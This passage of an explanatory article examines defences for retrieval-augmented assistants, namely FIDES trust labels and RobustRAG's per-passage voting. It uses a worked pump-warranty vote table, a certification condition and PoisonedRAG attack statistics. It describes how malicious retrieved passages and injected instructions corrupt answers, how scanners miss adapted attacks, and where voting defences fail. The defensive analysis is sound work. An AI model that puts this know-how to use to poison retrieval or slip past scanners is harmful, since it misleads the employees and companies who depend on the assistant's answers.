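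Labelling each email by its sender would be better than labelling the whole mailbox. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the pipeline needn't rely on a name in the text. But if an authenticated coworker forwarded a stranger's email, the stranger's words would arrive with the coworker's label.

Another option is to relabel a document as trusted if a scanner finds no injected instructions in it. Costa and colleagues mention this but warn against weakening the guarantee by relying on such scanners. Scanners have often missed attacks adapted to evade them, and here each miss would label the attacker's text as trusted.

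### When the label is right and the answer is wrong

An answer correctly labelled as untrusted can still be false, and the employee in accounts may believe it and send the payment by hand.

The FIDES results leave out some attacks of this kind. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, and 14 against a stricter version that never opened its variables. The researchers inspected these cases and discounted all of them, some because they changed only the text of an answer and not what the agent did. That is fair for a system meant to control actions, but for an assistant that only answers questions, a changed answer is the main danger. Microsoft's launch post advises developers to use ordinary tools without FIDES if "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action".

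A trusted label can also make a mistake harder to spot. The intern who typed £240,000 for the Leeds office's costs is an employee using an internal folder, so the wrong figure would count as trusted and an assistant would be allowed to act on it.

### RobustRAG and a vote among passages

RobustRAG, described by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, is designed to protect the answer itself. It has a model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. A malicious passage can therefore affect only the answer generated from it, however persuasive it is and whatever instructions it contains.

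The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about a pump with a two-year warranty. Any malicious passages all give the warranty as ten years, and passages that don't mention the warranty aren't counted.

| Retrieved passages | Votes for two years | Votes for ten years | No vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
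| Two malicious, five honest ones that give the term | 5 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| Six malicious, four honest ones that give the term | 4 | 6 | 0 | Wrong |
| Two malicious, one honest one that gives the term | 1 | 2 | 7 | Wrong |

In the third row, eight of the ten passages are honest and the vote still fails, because only the passages that contain the answer can help. Xiang and colleagues accept that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones. If *v*₁ is the number of honest votes for the leading answer, *v*₂ the number for the runner-up and *m* the number of malicious passages, the result is certain when

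*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *m*

In the first row this is 5 − 0 > 2, so no wording of the two malicious passages could have changed the result.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "two years" and "24 months" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers, keeps those that appear often enough and gives them to the model to write a final answer. If *n* passages produced an answer, the study's default for short answers keeps any keyword found in at least

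min(0.2*n*, 3)

of them. In the first row *n* is 7, so the threshold is 1.4 and "ten years", with two votes, survives alongside "two years". The model then has to choose between them from an alphabetical list that doesn't include the vote counts. Doubling the 0.2 to 0.4, as the researchers did for long answers, raises the threshold to 2.8 and removes the false term. It could also remove a correct detail that only two passages mention.

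The default makes more sense for the main attack in the RobustRAG paper, where one of ten passages is malicious. On one set of 100 short-answer questions, a PoisonedRAG attack on the Mistral-7B model succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary RAG and 15% against RobustRAG's keyword version. The keyword version also raised the share of correct answers under attack from 16% to 72%. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and ordinary RAG 69%.

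Xiang and colleagues also proved that, for 38% of these questions, no single malicious passage could make the answer wrong. That share fell to zero when half the passages were malicious. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its long answers were also worse, with Mistral's score for short biographies falling from 78 to 65 out of 100. A second version, which combines the model's predictions for each next word, scored up to 71.

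### Newer tests and questions with one source

In later work, combining answers from separate groups of passages greatly reduced DenialRAG's success, which suggests that the approach still helps against a single planted document. It would do little against the original PoisonedRAG test, where planted texts made up nearly all of the five passages in the prompt.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method, draws several groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines the results. Its default test makes 20% of the texts malicious, rounded down to one of the eight. If the groups are random, about 38% of them will contain that text. With two malicious texts, about 64% would contain at least one, so a good result on the default test may not hold for a slightly larger attack. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of malicious passages during retrieval, before the vote.

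Answering from each passage alone also fails when the answer depends on two of them. The pump warranty and its indoor-use limit are in different chunks, so the chunk that gives the warranty's length would produce a confident answer that omits the limit. Xiang and colleagues tested questions that could be answered from a single passage, and suggest splitting more complex questions into parts. But an employee who asks how long the warranty lasts may not know to ask about its limits.

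Many company questions have only one good source, as in the third row of the voting table, and labels could help with those. RobustRAG gives each passage an equal vote and ignores rankings and dates because attackers can manipulate them. A label based on an authenticated source is harder to fake, so an assistant could answer from the company's approved warranty terms even if two outside emails disagreed. But the only trusted source for the Leeds office's costs is the intern's file.
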